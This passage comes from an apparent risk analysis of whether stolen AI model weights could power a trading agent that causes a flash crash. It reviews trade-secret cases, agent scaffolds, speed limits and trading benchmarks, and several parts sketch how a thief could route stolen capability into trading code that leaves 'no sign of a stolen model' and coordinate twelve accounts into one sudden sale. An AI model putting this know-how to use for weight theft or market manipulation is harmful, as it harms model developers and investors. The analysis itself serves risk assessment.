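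A jury convicted Agrawal under the same two laws, and he received three years in prison. The Second Circuit upheld both convictions in August 2013. His case differed from Aleynikov's under the stolen-property law because he had taken the code on physical pages, while Aleynikov had sent it electronically. Under the espionage law, the cases differed in how prosecutors had presented them. They had told Aleynikov's jury that the product was Goldman's trading system itself. In Agrawal's case, the products were the securities that Société Générale traded, which were certainly in commerce, and the code was related to them.

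One of the three judges, Rosemary Pooler, dissented on the espionage charge because the facts of the two cases were nearly identical and the law was the same. Her argument seems stronger, since Goldman's code was just as closely related to the securities that Goldman traded. The disagreement matters less today because in December 2012 Congress extended the law to secrets related to a product or service that a company uses, or intends to use, in commerce, which includes a firm's private trading system.

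### What prosecutors must prove, and whether model weights fit

To convict someone of trade-secret theft under the amended federal law, prosecutors must prove roughly the following:

- The owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information is valuable because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by lawful means.
- It relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce.
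- The defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission.
- He meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically.
- He intended to injure the owner, or knew that he would.

The weights of a closed model probably qualify as a trade secret, because they are expensive to produce and competitors cannot look them up. The developer would also have to prove that it had tried to keep them secret, and the security measures that RAND recommends would help it do so. This requirement often decides who wins, according to *The Huawei Verdict*, a National Law Review article about a November 2026 case in which a jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal American technology. A developer that let contractors copy its weights freely might lose on this point. An open-weight model is not a secret, though its licence may still restrict its use.

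The requirement to injure the owner is less clearly met, because the developer loses no customers if the group in the hypothetical steals a model and trades shares with it. But in *United States v. Jin*, a case unrelated to trading, another federal appeals court read the requirement broadly. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute* (2013), the injury need not be ordinary competitive harm, and the thief need not plan to pass the secret to anyone else. A group that kept the model for its own trading could therefore still be guilty.

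Whether the stolen-property law applies may depend on how the weights are taken. Under the reasoning in Aleynikov's appeal, a thief who sends them over a network has not moved stolen goods, but one who carries them out on a drive owned by the company has. This would be a strange way to distinguish two thefts of the same file. Trade-secret law does not depend on this distinction, which helps developers.

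Trade-secret law also protects only the secret's owner. The investors who sold at the bottom of the hypothetical flash crash would have no claim under it, because they did not own the secret.

### A thief who traded and lost

Yihao Pu used files he stole to trade, which Aleynikov and Agrawal apparently did not do. According to the Justice Department's *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets*, he copied thousands of files from a New Jersey trading firm in March 2010, the day before he resigned. He then joined Citadel, a large Chicago firm, got around its security and copied thousands more. The Citadel files contained the outputs of its alphas. Pu put these into his own high-frequency strategy and ran it in his personal investment account, hoping to reproduce Citadel's trading.

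Pu lost about $40,000, although the prosecutor had called the New Jersey firm's system "proven" and said that the stolen material generated millions of dollars in profit each year. Citadel confronted him in August 2011 about suspicious activity on his work computer, and a friend later threw six of his hard drives into a canal.

What Pu took may explain part of his loss. Midpage's *United States v. Yihao Pu* (2016), a digest of the appeal, distinguishes source code from output data, and Pu argued that he had taken only outputs. An alpha's output predicts particular prices at a particular time, so a file of old outputs won't predict tomorrow's prices, though it might help a skilled person work out the formula behind them. One trader's loss is also weak evidence about stolen code in general, because he may have been unlucky or bad at trading.

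Pu pleaded guilty and received three years in prison. The trial judge had found that he intended to cause a loss of about $12 million, roughly what the two firms had spent developing the stolen material. In 2016 an appeals court threw out the sentence because no evidence showed that he intended a loss that large. It also cancelled an order to pay Citadel more than $750,000 for its investigation, since the government had not fully accounted for the costs. His guilt was not in question, and a case can succeed even if the thief made no money, as the title of JD Supra's *Financial Gain Not Required to Prevail* indicates.

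Justia's *United States v. Pu* (2016) notes that people who steal computer trade secrets normally sell them to a company or go to work for one. This makes sense for trading code because a company may already have the equipment and staff the thief lacks.

### Richard Ho and One R Squared

The case against Richard Ho seemed likely to provide the missing example of stolen code that made money. Ho, a computer scientist, joined Headlands in 2019 on more than $1 million a year. According to Headlands, he secretly founded a trading firm, One R Squared, in the spring of 2021 and left Headlands that August. Prosecutors said that One R Squared began trading in Chinese markets in the spring of 2022 and later moved to two large futures exchanges, CME and ICE.

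Prosecutors accused Ho of building his firm's software from Headlands' atoms and alphas, which had cost more than $1 billion to develop, and of making cosmetic changes to disguise the copying. Investment Executive's *Quant trader accused of stealing code* reports that the January 2025 indictment also alleges that the theft let Ho start trading "successfully" in a short time, and that he told employees to delete the history of his firm's code.

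Nobody has published One R Squared's profits. Headlands claimed that the new firm took over its trades and cost it tens of millions of dollars a month, but Headlands was suing for damages. It also claimed that Tower, which had hired Agrawal, put $15 million into One R Squared and handled its trades. Prosecutors did not accuse Tower of wrongdoing. Tower described One R Squared as an outside service provider and said there was no evidence that its own code contained any Headlands code.

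Ho said he had written the code himself. The prosecutors' best answer came from Lena Lowenstine, an FBI expert who had reverse-engineered software for the National Security Agency. She testified on 2 September at a hearing that the judge held without a jury to decide which experts could appear at the trial (Lee, 2026, in *Extra*). Lowenstine had compared Headlands' files with One R Squared's and thought they were like two textbooks with the same chapters and sections, whose corresponding sentences had the same meaning. Both programs contained one third as a decimal with fifteen threes. She said the developers' choices matched 32 times and concluded that Ho's code derived from Headlands'.

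The fifteen threes are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because the number format that most programs use for decimals is reliable to about 15 digits, and two programmers could easily stop at the same place. A long series of such matches would be harder to explain as coincidence, but it could also arise if both firms had followed the same textbook or common practice. To rule this out, an expert would need to compare Headlands' code with that of other trading firms. Lowenstine had compared it only with One R Squared's, and Headlands had chosen the files. Under questioning, she said she had no training in financial markets and did not recognise the abbreviation HFT.

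The judge, Jeannette Vargas, wanted to know which textbook the defence expert, Mark Hendricks, had seen the code in. This suggests he had argued that some of it was already public. She said the key question was whether the code was unique or whether 20 or so other firms used it. If they did, it would be hard to call the code a secret, and the similarities would prove much less. Vargas was also concerned about the qualifications of the other expert, Lowenstine, and about how little the defence had disclosed of what Hendricks would say.

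Prosecutors had also been slow to say exactly which code was secret. In 2025 Ho's lawyer complained that the government had given him only 61 snippets, although it had seized 15 terabytes of his firm's files. Bloomberg Law's *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed* (2026) reports that Vargas refused in June to dismiss the charge for being too vague. But she ordered prosecutors to give Ho more information about the code, according to Law360's *USA v. HO*.

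The trial opened on 5 November 2026. Ho's lawyers told the jury that he had not used any secret recipe (Brush, 2026, *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*). The jury began deliberating on 2 December and the next day acquitted him of trade-secret theft and fraud (Brush, 2026, *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets*).

Jurors do not have to give reasons for a verdict. They may have believed that Ho wrote the code, thought that it was too common to be a secret, or found the evidence too technical to be sure. Keri Axel, a former prosecutor, told Dolmetsch in 2025 that the case looked strong but that highly technical cases are hard to prove. The acquittal does not settle Headlands' own lawsuit, which was on hold during the prosecution and has a lower standard of proof. Nobody has proved that One R Squared's code was stolen, so for now the firm cannot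 be used as an example of stolen code that made money.

### Strategies that people carry in their heads

If Headlands' Tuesday pattern were real, an employee could steal it without copying anything, just by remembering two metals and two times. Ernest Chan, a veteran trader whom Dolmetsch interviewed, said that people in his field often take just the concept to their next firm and that nobody can stop them from using it.

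In April 2024, Jane Street, one of the most profitable trading firms in the world, sued Millennium, a large hedge fund, and two traders who had left to work there, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood. It accused them of using its secret strategy for trading options in India, which it said had earned about $1 billion in 2023. (An option is a contract that gives the right to buy or sell something at a set price.) The dispute was mainly about what the traders knew rather than copied files. The traders and Millennium denied using any secrets and said the traders were relying on their own skill and experience. The two sides settled in December 2024 without publishing the terms, so no court decided how much of the disputed knowledge was Jane Street's secret and how much was the traders' own skill.

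The case still suggests that a strategy can be valuable to a competitor without its code. A competitor that already has capital, market access and programmers, as Millennium did, may need only the idea and can build the rest. The group in the hypothetical has far fewer resources and would need more of the code.

Unlike a trading strategy, a model with a trillion weights is too large for anyone to memorise. A dispute over stolen weights ought to be easier to decide than Ho's case. A matching file would be very strong evidence of copying, and it would be hard to argue that 20 other companies had independently arrived at the same numbers. But the owner would first have to get hold of the thief's copy, which may be on a rented server abroad, and if the thief had trained the model further, the numbers would no longer match exactly.

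### What trading code needs around it

Chan called well-built trading code a "gold mine", but only if the right infrastructure supports it. Even the simple Tuesday strategy needs several things that are not in the code.

A stolen trading strategy needs live prices. A professional trading firm usually gets them directly from the exchange, while a cheaper feed may arrive late or leave out most of the order book. The strategy also needs market access. Ho's work at Headlands had included arranging connections with foreign exchanges and brokers, and Headlands complained that he later used this knowledge for himself. The software that handles prices and market access can be stolen too. In another case, the Justice Department's *Computer Engineer Arrested For Theft Of Proprietary Trading Code From His Employer* describes a charge against Zhengquan Zhang over code for trading platforms as well as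 trading models. But a thief can't copy an account at a broker or a place in the exchange's data centre.

Speed matters more if the owner is still trading on the same signal. In the order book shown earlier, only 400 shares were on offer at $100.02. If the signal predicts a rise, the owner buys those 400 shares, and a thief whose order arrives a millisecond later has to pay more or go without. But Headlands claimed that Tower's fast platform let One R Squared get to the trades before Headlands could. If that was right, the code was worth more on Tower's equipment than on Headlands's own.

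A thief must also calibrate the code, which means setting its numbers to suit the conditions in which it runs. Suppose a firm's program trades whenever it expects a gain of more than 0.10 cents a share, because that covers the firm's costs. A thief who pays 0.20 cents a share and leaves the setting alone will lose money on average on trades with an expected gain between those two figures. He can easily correct this setting if he understands it, but a real system may have thousands, and the people who know why each has its value still work for the owner.

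The thief also needs capital. Futures traders must deposit money to cover possible losses, and those who earn a tiny amount on each trade must trade a great deal to pay for their equipment. The $15 million that Tower allegedly provided gives some idea of what it costs to start a professional operation. More money helps only up to a point, because large orders move prices against the trader.

Finally, the signal has to keep working. David Meister, Ho's lawyer, compared trading code to an open can of Coke that "quickly goes stale". Markets change, and other traders find the same patterns. If enough people sell platinum at 2:29 on Tuesdays, the price falls before 2:30 and the later sellers earn nothing. A theft can speed this up. Tower told the court that its trade secrets would lose their value "almost instantly" if a competitor learned them.

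A simple formula shows why decay hurts a thief more than the owner. Suppose a signal earns e cents a share before costs when someone steals it, and that this amount halves every h months. With costs of c cents a share, the profit after t months is

profit per share = e × 2^(−t/h) − c.

Suppose a signal initially earns 0.30 cents a share before costs (e), and this profit halves every 12 months (h). If the owner's costs are 0.10 cents a share, the signal stays profitable for 19 months. If the thief's costs are 0.20 cents, because his broker charges more and his orders arrive later, it stays profitable for seven months. One R Squared took about a year from its founding to its first trades. A thief with these costs who took as long would start out losing 0.05 cents a share.

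These numbers are invented, and real signals may decay much faster or slower. The staleness argument also applies better to finished alphas than to the parts and methods used to build them. Someone who understands the atoms can combine them into new alphas when the old ones stop working. This may be why firms go to court over code that their opponents call worthless.

A general AI model comes with no alpha, so the thief has no secret signal that could go stale, but also no ready-made way to make money. The group in the hypothetical would have to find its own signals or rely on the model to find them. It would otherwise need less than Ho did, because an agent that trades on news through ordinary brokerage accounts can use the broker's prices and connections and doesn't need a server beside the exchange.

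### Thefts that never reach court

In these cases, competitors or investors were apparently willing to pay for people with valuable knowledge, but no court found that anyone had made money by trading with stolen code. Some thieves may still have done so. The trading result is known only for Pu, who lost money, and one case is very little evidence of how often thieves succeed.

The cases that reach court are also not a fair sample. Suppose that employees steal trading code 100 times and make money with it 20 times. If half of the failures reach court but only one in twenty of the successes does, the public sees 40 failures and one success, so the success rate looks like about 2 per cent instead of 20. Successful thieves may be better at hiding, and a competitor that profits from stolen code has a strong reason to settle quietly. Some disputes never reach a public court. Headlands said it could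 not sue Tower because both belong to CME, which requires its members to use arbitration.

The bias could also run the other way, because a thief who trades against the owner on the same signal takes some of the owner's profit, and the owner may notice. Headlands said that it was losing trades to One R Squared. In a similar, newer lawsuit, the trading firm DRW claims that an employee stole parts of an algorithm and a strategy for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and profited against the firm while still working there. *Trading Firm Says Ex-Worker Stole Prediction Market Strategy* (Perera, 2026) reported the suit in November. If DRW proves its claim, its case will provide the example that the Ho trial did not.

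The defendants in these cases were all insiders, as Linwei Ding was at Google. Their employers knew who they were, could search their work computers and had a local court to turn to. An outside hacker who stole trading code and ran it in another country might never be brought to court, so these cases are least informative about outsiders who would break into an AI company.

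## How a general AI model becomes a trading agent, and how fast it can act

Stolen trading code already contains a strategy, but a general AI model only responds to the text it receives. To make it trade, someone has to build a scaffold, which is software that collects market information, asks the model what to do and turns the answer into an order. Researchers have published designs that do most of this, so there is good support for the first half of the third claim, that a general AI model can trade. Whether it can trade fast enough depends on which traders it competes against.

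### One decision, from news to order

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold that imitates the departments of a trading firm. The group in the hypothetical might use it to decide whether to buy or sell one company's shares on a given day.

Four analysts, each a language model with its own instructions and tools, start work at the same time. The fundamentals analyst reviews the company's accounts and insiders' trades in its shares. The sentiment analyst searches Reddit and X and scores the mood of the posts. The news analyst reads articles and government announcements. The technical analyst runs code on past prices to calculate measures of trend and momentum. Each writes a short report and saves it where the other roles can find it.

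Two researchers read the reports and argue, one for buying the shares and one against. After a fixed number of rounds, a model acting as facilitator picks the view that prevailed. The trader then decides whether to buy, sell or hold and how much to trade, and writes down its reasons. Three risk managers, one bold, one cautious and one neutral, debate the plan and can adjust it. A fund manager, also a model, gives final approval.

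One such decision takes 11 requests to a language model and more than 20 tool calls, such as searches and price lookups. Outside the debates, the roles exchange structured reports because Xiao and colleagues think details get lost or distorted as a conversation grows.

In their test, a simulator carried out the trades on prices from January to March 2024, with one round of decisions per trading day, and no order reached a broker. Wang and Saxena found that none of the public code they examined can send an order, which suggests that this is normal for academic designs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the output of such a system as buy or sell advice to a human manager. If a person has to act on the advice, the system isn't yet a trading agent in the strict sense.

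The missing step only requires a program that puts "sell 500 shares" into the form a broker accepts. Some brokers now provide the connection themselves. Robinhood (2026) presented its May launch as a way to avoid the workarounds and unofficial connections that agents needed elsewhere. Its customers' agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, which The Information, a technology news site, describes as a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. The standard does not tie the agent to any particular model. A customer with some technical skill can therefore assemble the whole chain, from reading the news to placing an order, from parts made by others.

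### What the model contributes

In this chain the model reads inputs, generates arguments and makes the final judgement, but its only information about today's market comes from the scaffold. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) points out that the software around a financial agent has to preserve the conventions, timing and provenance of the data from one step to the next.

Mistakes in any of these can lead a good model to make a bad trade. An example of a convention failure is giving the model only raw prices when a company splits each $100 share into two worth $50. Shareholders lose nothing, but the split looks to the model like a 50 per cent crash. A timing failure would be to give the model yesterday's closing price as the current price. If the scaffold drops provenance, meaning where information came from, a false report from an anonymous account looks the same to the model as an announcement by the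 company.

The scaffold can also do the arithmetic. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to calculate trend, momentum and volatility, so the same prices always produce the same figures, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question.

Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview for difficult reasoning and cheaper models for fetching and summarising data. These models are now old, but a user can replace them with any other model, including a stolen one, without rewriting the scaffold.

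A thief might not need the whole imitation firm either. Li and colleagues tested a similar chain, from analysts through a researcher and a trader to a risk manager, and compared results from stopping it at different stages. Extending the chain from the analysts to the trader greatly reduced the worst fall in the value of the holdings. Adding the risk manager brought no systematic benefit, because it mostly behaved as the trader did, so Li and colleagues left it out of their later experiments. This was only one experiment, on three large technology companies over three months, but the result is plausible because a model told to manage risk is likely to miss the same problems as the same model told to trade.

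Xiao and colleagues think the system's decisions are easier to understand than those of older trading models because a person can read the reasons in its written reports. A study by Li and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. It compared language models with 19 human volunteers who went through the same information in stages. The volunteers mostly kept to their early judgements, while the models' intermediate decisions often differed sharply from their final ones. If an agent leans towards buying until the last stage and then sells, its earlier reports do not explain the sale, so anyone investigating a crash would want evidence beyond the agent's own account.

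### Races that last millionths of a second

The best evidence on how fast traders race to accept or cancel outdated offers comes from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data shows only the winner of each race, because the order book doesn't record orders that arrive too late.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, also identified the traders who lost speed races. They obtained every message between traders and the exchange for the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and late cancellations. The exchange had timestamped each message to the microsecond.

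The study found 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by between 5 and 10 microseconds. Some races were much less close, so the median lead was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the exchange processed the message that arrived second before the one that arrived first, because of small random delays in its own computers.

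A share's races together took up only 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 per cent of its trading volume. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They also lost many, so being among the fastest did not guarantee a win, but hardly any other firms were competitive.

A later version of the study, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), appeared in the peer-reviewed *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but the data is now 11 years old. According to the 2021 version, firms had by then begun to measure the race in nanoseconds, or billionths of a second, so today's leads may well be shorter. The share of volume also depends on what counts as a race, and it rose to 44 per cent when Aquilina and colleagues allowed up to three milliseconds between messages.

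### The gap in numbers

Wang and Saxena give a decision time of more than 240 seconds for TradingAgents, which is more than 24 million times as long as a ten-microsecond lead. About four races take place in an average FTSE 100 share in 240 seconds.

Nobody built TradingAgents for speed, and a simpler agent could be much faster. Suppose a trader gets rid of the analysts and debates, shows a quick model one headline and asks for one word, "buy", "sell" or "hold". If the answer takes half a second, the gap is still

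0.5 seconds ÷ 0.00001 seconds = 50,000.

Half a second is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it, because the hardware sets a limit far above ten microseconds. To produce a token, a server must read the parameters that the model uses for that token from its chips' memory. Suppose the model of 1.05 trillion parameters described earlier uses 32 billion of them for each token, at one byte each. An H200 chip can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so eight of them can read 38.4, and

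32 billion bytes ÷ 38.4 trillion bytes a second = 0.00083 seconds, or about 830 microseconds.

This is the minimum time that server needs to produce a one-token answer. It excludes the time to read the headline, move data between the chips and send the order. More chips or faster memory would shorten it, but the server would need to be more than 80 times faster just to fit this step into ten microseconds.

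Distance also adds delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. If the group rents a server 100 kilometres from the exchange, prices take half a millisecond to reach it and orders take another half a millisecond to reach the exchange. The group would lose most races even if its model answered instantly.

| Delay | Microseconds | Multiple of a ten-microsecond lead |
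|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the most common lead in London, 2015 | 10 | 1 |
| Mean lead | 79 | 8 |
| One token from the large model, at the hardware limit | 830 | 83 |
| Fibre to a server 100 km away and back | 1,000 | 100 |
| Quick one-word answer (assumed) | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| One TradingAgents decision | 240,000,000 | 24 million |

### Giving the fast work to another program

A language model can still influence very fast trading if it does its work in advance. It could supervise a fast program, write one, or help train a much smaller model.

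As a supervisor, the model might choose the settings for a small program that makes offers to buy and sell. In the order book shown earlier, the program could offer to buy 300 shares at $100.00 and sell 300 at $100.02. Every five minutes, the model would read the news and set the gap between the two prices, the number of shares to offer and the number the program may hold. If the company is about to announce its results, the model might widen the two-cent spread to 20 cents and cut the offers to 50 shares. When the price moves, the program cancels its offers within microseconds, without consulting the model. Even a system as slow as TradingAgents could keep to this schedule with a minute to spare.

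In this arrangement, the thief has to keep the whole original AI system running throughout the trading day. But the model doesn't help win the races, which depend on the small program, the equipment and a place near the exchange. A thief who takes a model from an AI developer gets none of these, and trading firms guard their fast programs closely. The settings can also go out of date. If bad news breaks ten seconds after an update, the program keeps making offers on the old assumptions for almost five minutes unless it has its own rule for stopping.

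Using a model to write the trading program is better documented. Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier system, QuantAgent, in which one model turns a trader's idea into a script and another criticises it. The system then tries the code in the market and uses the results to improve the critic. Alpha-GPT, a related system, keeps a person involved in the search for trading signals. Wang and Saxena call such systems alpha miners because they produce signals that other programs can trade on.

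That product is ordinary source code, much like the alphas that Headlands accused Richard Ho of taking. On the right equipment, it could react as quickly as human-written code. No part of the AI system needs to be present during trading, so an investigator who seized the trading server would find a program of perhaps a few hundred lines and no sign of a stolen model.

This also makes theft less useful. A thief would need the model only to write and test the code, and an ordinary paid account would be enough for that, because requests for financial software look like normal work. The stolen copy would have an advantage only if it were better at the task than the models on sale, or if the thief wanted to hide the code from the model's developer.

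A small model can also make the fast decision itself. Reading all of its parameters within ten microseconds on one H200 limits it to

4.8 trillion bytes a second × 0.00001 seconds = 48 million bytes,

or 48 million parameters at one byte each. The large model has about 22,000 times as many. Specialised chips can avoid this particular limit by keeping the numbers beside the circuits that use them, though they then have room for only a small model. Aquilina and colleagues mention that trading firms already put some of their algorithms directly onto hardware instead of running them as software.

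How much a small model retains from the original AI system depends on its task. A model that predicts the next price from the order book would probably retain nothing, because it would learn more from records of past trading than from a language model. The thief could train it on those records without stealing an AI system. Distillation would be more useful for reading news. The language model could label several hundred thousand old headlines as good, bad or irrelevant for a company's share price, and the small model could be trained on those labels. A small model with 100 million parameters would need at least 21 microseconds per headline on one H200, and considerably longer in practice. That might be fast enough to beat many other news traders.

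The student model would have one narrow skill. It could not explain its choice or check the story against the company's accounts, which are the abilities someone would want a leading model for.

### Agents already at work

The clearest public figures on use come from retail brokers, and Robinhood's are the most detailed. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026, when the company had 27.7 million customers. By late September there were 150,000 such accounts, as mentioned earlier, and Roberts puts the number of customers at roughly 29 million. The share of customers with agent accounts had about doubled, from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent.

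However, growth slowed from about 12,000 new accounts a week in the first six weeks to about 7,000 a week over the next twelve. This was before Robinhood offered agents that need no technical knowledge, which may attract different customers. Wang and Saxena also give the figure of 150,000, but it comes from Robinhood each time, so repeating it doesn't confirm it. Some customers may also have tried their accounts only once.

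Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) says that they were using Robinhood's tools that often. The figure is more likely to count tool uses than trades, since an agent may use a tool just to look up a price. It works out at 200 uses a day per account. If these agents needed about 20 tool uses for each decision, as TradingAgents does, they would make about ten decisions a day per account.

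Customers' uses of the agents also suggest a slow pace. In Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), Robinhood's Abhishek Fatehpuria says some people were "setting up hypotheses" and others were rebalancing, which means bringing their holdings back to the proportions they want. Rebalancing a pension, for example, doesn't require reactions in microseconds. Roberts describes a feature called Loops, which can check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight.

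Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase, like Robinhood, let customers connect their own agents. Wang and Saxena also name RockAlpha and Composer, whose agents manage real money. These examples don't show how professional trading firms use language models. The court cases over trading secrets suggest that a firm using one to write its high-speed trading code would have good reason not to disclose it.

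### The speed that a stolen model could have

A stolen language model that made each trading decision itself could not win races in London. It could still trade there, because anyone can buy at the ask or sell at the bid without being first, and about 78 per cent of the volume in the largest shares was traded outside races, or 56 per cent on a looser definition of a race.

A slow agent would do badly as a market maker. In the races that Aquilina and colleagues measured, traders outside the six fastest firms made 58 per cent of the accepted offers, by value, but did only about 20 per cent of the accepting. The fast firms mostly profited from other people's outdated offers. An agent that needs four minutes to reconsider an offer would leave it in the order book through several races, so it would be safer accepting other people's offers and paying the spread.

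Shares in smaller companies have fewer races. The next 250 shares after the FTSE 100 averaged 70 races a day each, and a quarter of them had about two a day or fewer. The group in the hypothetical was trading a small company's shares, so a slow agent would face fewer races.

Even TradingAgents might be fast enough to compete with people reading the news, since it takes four minutes, a quarter of the time that the Emulex fall lasted. Prices probably react faster now because many more computers process the news, but a single request to a quick model takes much less than four minutes. Once the model has decided, ordinary software can send orders from all twelve accounts within milliseconds. The accounts in the hypothetical can therefore produce the sudden sale without high-frequency trading, as long as they all act on one decision at the same moment.

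The group could trade at high frequency if the model wrote or supervised a fast trading program. Together, the model and program might meet the EU's legal definition of high-frequency trading, which does not limit how long a supervising model can take to respond. But the group would also need direct price data and a server at the exchange, and the stolen model could help only with the program.

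## Whether the agent would make money, and what theft would add

A trader who can't win on speed has to predict prices better than the people on the other side of his trades. Researchers and companies have repeatedly tested whether language models can do this. Most of the agents lost money or earned less than someone who held the market, and the better results are hard to tell from luck.

### Live contests

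The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by a start-up called Nof1. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model with $10,489, while the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799 left. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

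In the next season, eight models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests, with $10,000 per model in each contest. The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The winner was Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI. It made money in all four contests and gained 12 per cent on average, according to a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. If so, the other seven models had two profitable results between them in 28 attempts. An earlier Grok had come fifth in the first season, and OpenAI's entry rose from last to second. Newer versions and a different market may explain these changes, but so may chance.

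Azhang thinks the models trade too often. In one contest, Grok placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions. If each trade were worth $1,000 and cost 0.05 per cent, trading costs over the two weeks would have been $79 for Grok and $709 for Qwen, or 7 per cent of Qwen's starting money.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which customers put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 agents, all running on the same Qwen model. The agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually begin as internet jokes, for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account ended with 49 per cent of its starting value, and 16 per cent of accounts made a profit. The trial is a poor guide to share trading because every swap cost 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an agent that moved its whole balance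 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices had stayed still.

The same company ran a second trial from June to August 2026, in which its customers' agents traded crypto contracts with borrowed money, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. Fees were less than 0.15 per cent a trade, and Barton and colleagues calculate that the agents would have lost money even with no fees. One reason was that the agents typically borrowed just as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. In one week in August, 15 per cent of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of the exchange's ordinary customers, though the sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The company runs the platform on which customers set up these agents, so it had good reason to want better results, which makes the poor ones easier to believe.

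### Comparison with holding the market

Simulated share trading has produced more encouraging results. *StockBench* (2025) concluded that language-model agents can trade profitably, because most did better than buying and holding the shares. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reached the same conclusion in a live test, although one of its agent designs lost 39 per cent on Tesla shares with one model and gained 22 per cent with another.

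Three benchmarks from 2026 deducted trading costs. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a simulated million yuan each to trade ten Chinese shares. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on the 300 companies in a major Chinese index, with their names hidden. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gave six small and mid-sized models $100,000 each to trade 56 large American companies.

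| Test | Period | Agents' returns | Return from holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StockBench* | Four months | Several above 2% | 0.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | March to June 2026 | −3.6% to 10.8% | 1.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | −24.2% to 85.3% | 36.9% |
| Wang | January to November 2026 | −0.6% to 8.1% (model averages) | 12.1% |

An agent can beat the market without any skill at choosing shares. If it holds riskier shares than the average investor, it will usually earn more when prices rise and lose more when they fall. Zhu and colleagues tested ten models, and five beat the index. They then calculated how much of each agent's return came from the general rise in prices and how much from its preference for certain kinds of share, such as recent winners. The rest was its alpha from choosing individual shares. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, 0.2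 percentage points over 27 months. The other nine lost money through their choices, and the worst lost 78 points.

The same study included 18 conventional prediction programs, which learned only from past prices and trading volumes. The best gained 86.6 per cent, slightly more than the best language model, and its largest fall from a peak (its maximum drawdown) was 7 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the language model. Each program took between five minutes and about four hours to train on a single chip. A thief who wanted to trade Chinese shares could have done as well with one of these programs as with any of the language models.

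Wang made a similar calculation for 91 runs in three periods and found no run whose alpha was clearly different from zero. The average was −2.3 per cent a year, and the top of its margin of error was just above zero. The agents kept much of their money in cash, so they missed part of the rise in 2026 but lost less than the market in 2022. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, more than half of the gap between the best and worst models of 2026. These were not the strongest models available, and they could trade only once every five days, so a stronger model that traded more often might do better.

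*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent return. Its simulated brokerage account gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the main American share index gained 14.4 per cent. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its profit is not evidence that a language model can pick shares. The account also had a larger drawdown than the fund.

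TRUSTTRADE, the system by Li and colleagues that calculates its price signals with ordinary code, also collects reports from several models and gives more weight to the claims they share. In a simulation of early 2024, this filtering raised the average return on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares from about 10 per cent to 26 per cent, and the maximum drawdown from about 3 per cent to 8 per cent. The return was a little over three times the drawdown both with and without the filtering, as it would be if the agent had simply made larger bets. In a second simulation, run day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026, the system had higher returns and lower risk than its rivals, but the test was short and covered only three well-known companies. Li and colleagues left trading costs for future work.

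### Why backtests look better than trading

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. With a language model, the result can mislead because the model may have been trained on text about that period. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training ended, the link between its guesses and the actual moves was much weaker and may have been due to chance.

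Company names can trigger such memories. Zhu and colleagues found that a model given a company's real stock-market code recommended the shares as a "defensive blue-chip", although its only other data were price figures. When they hid the codes and kept the figures, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

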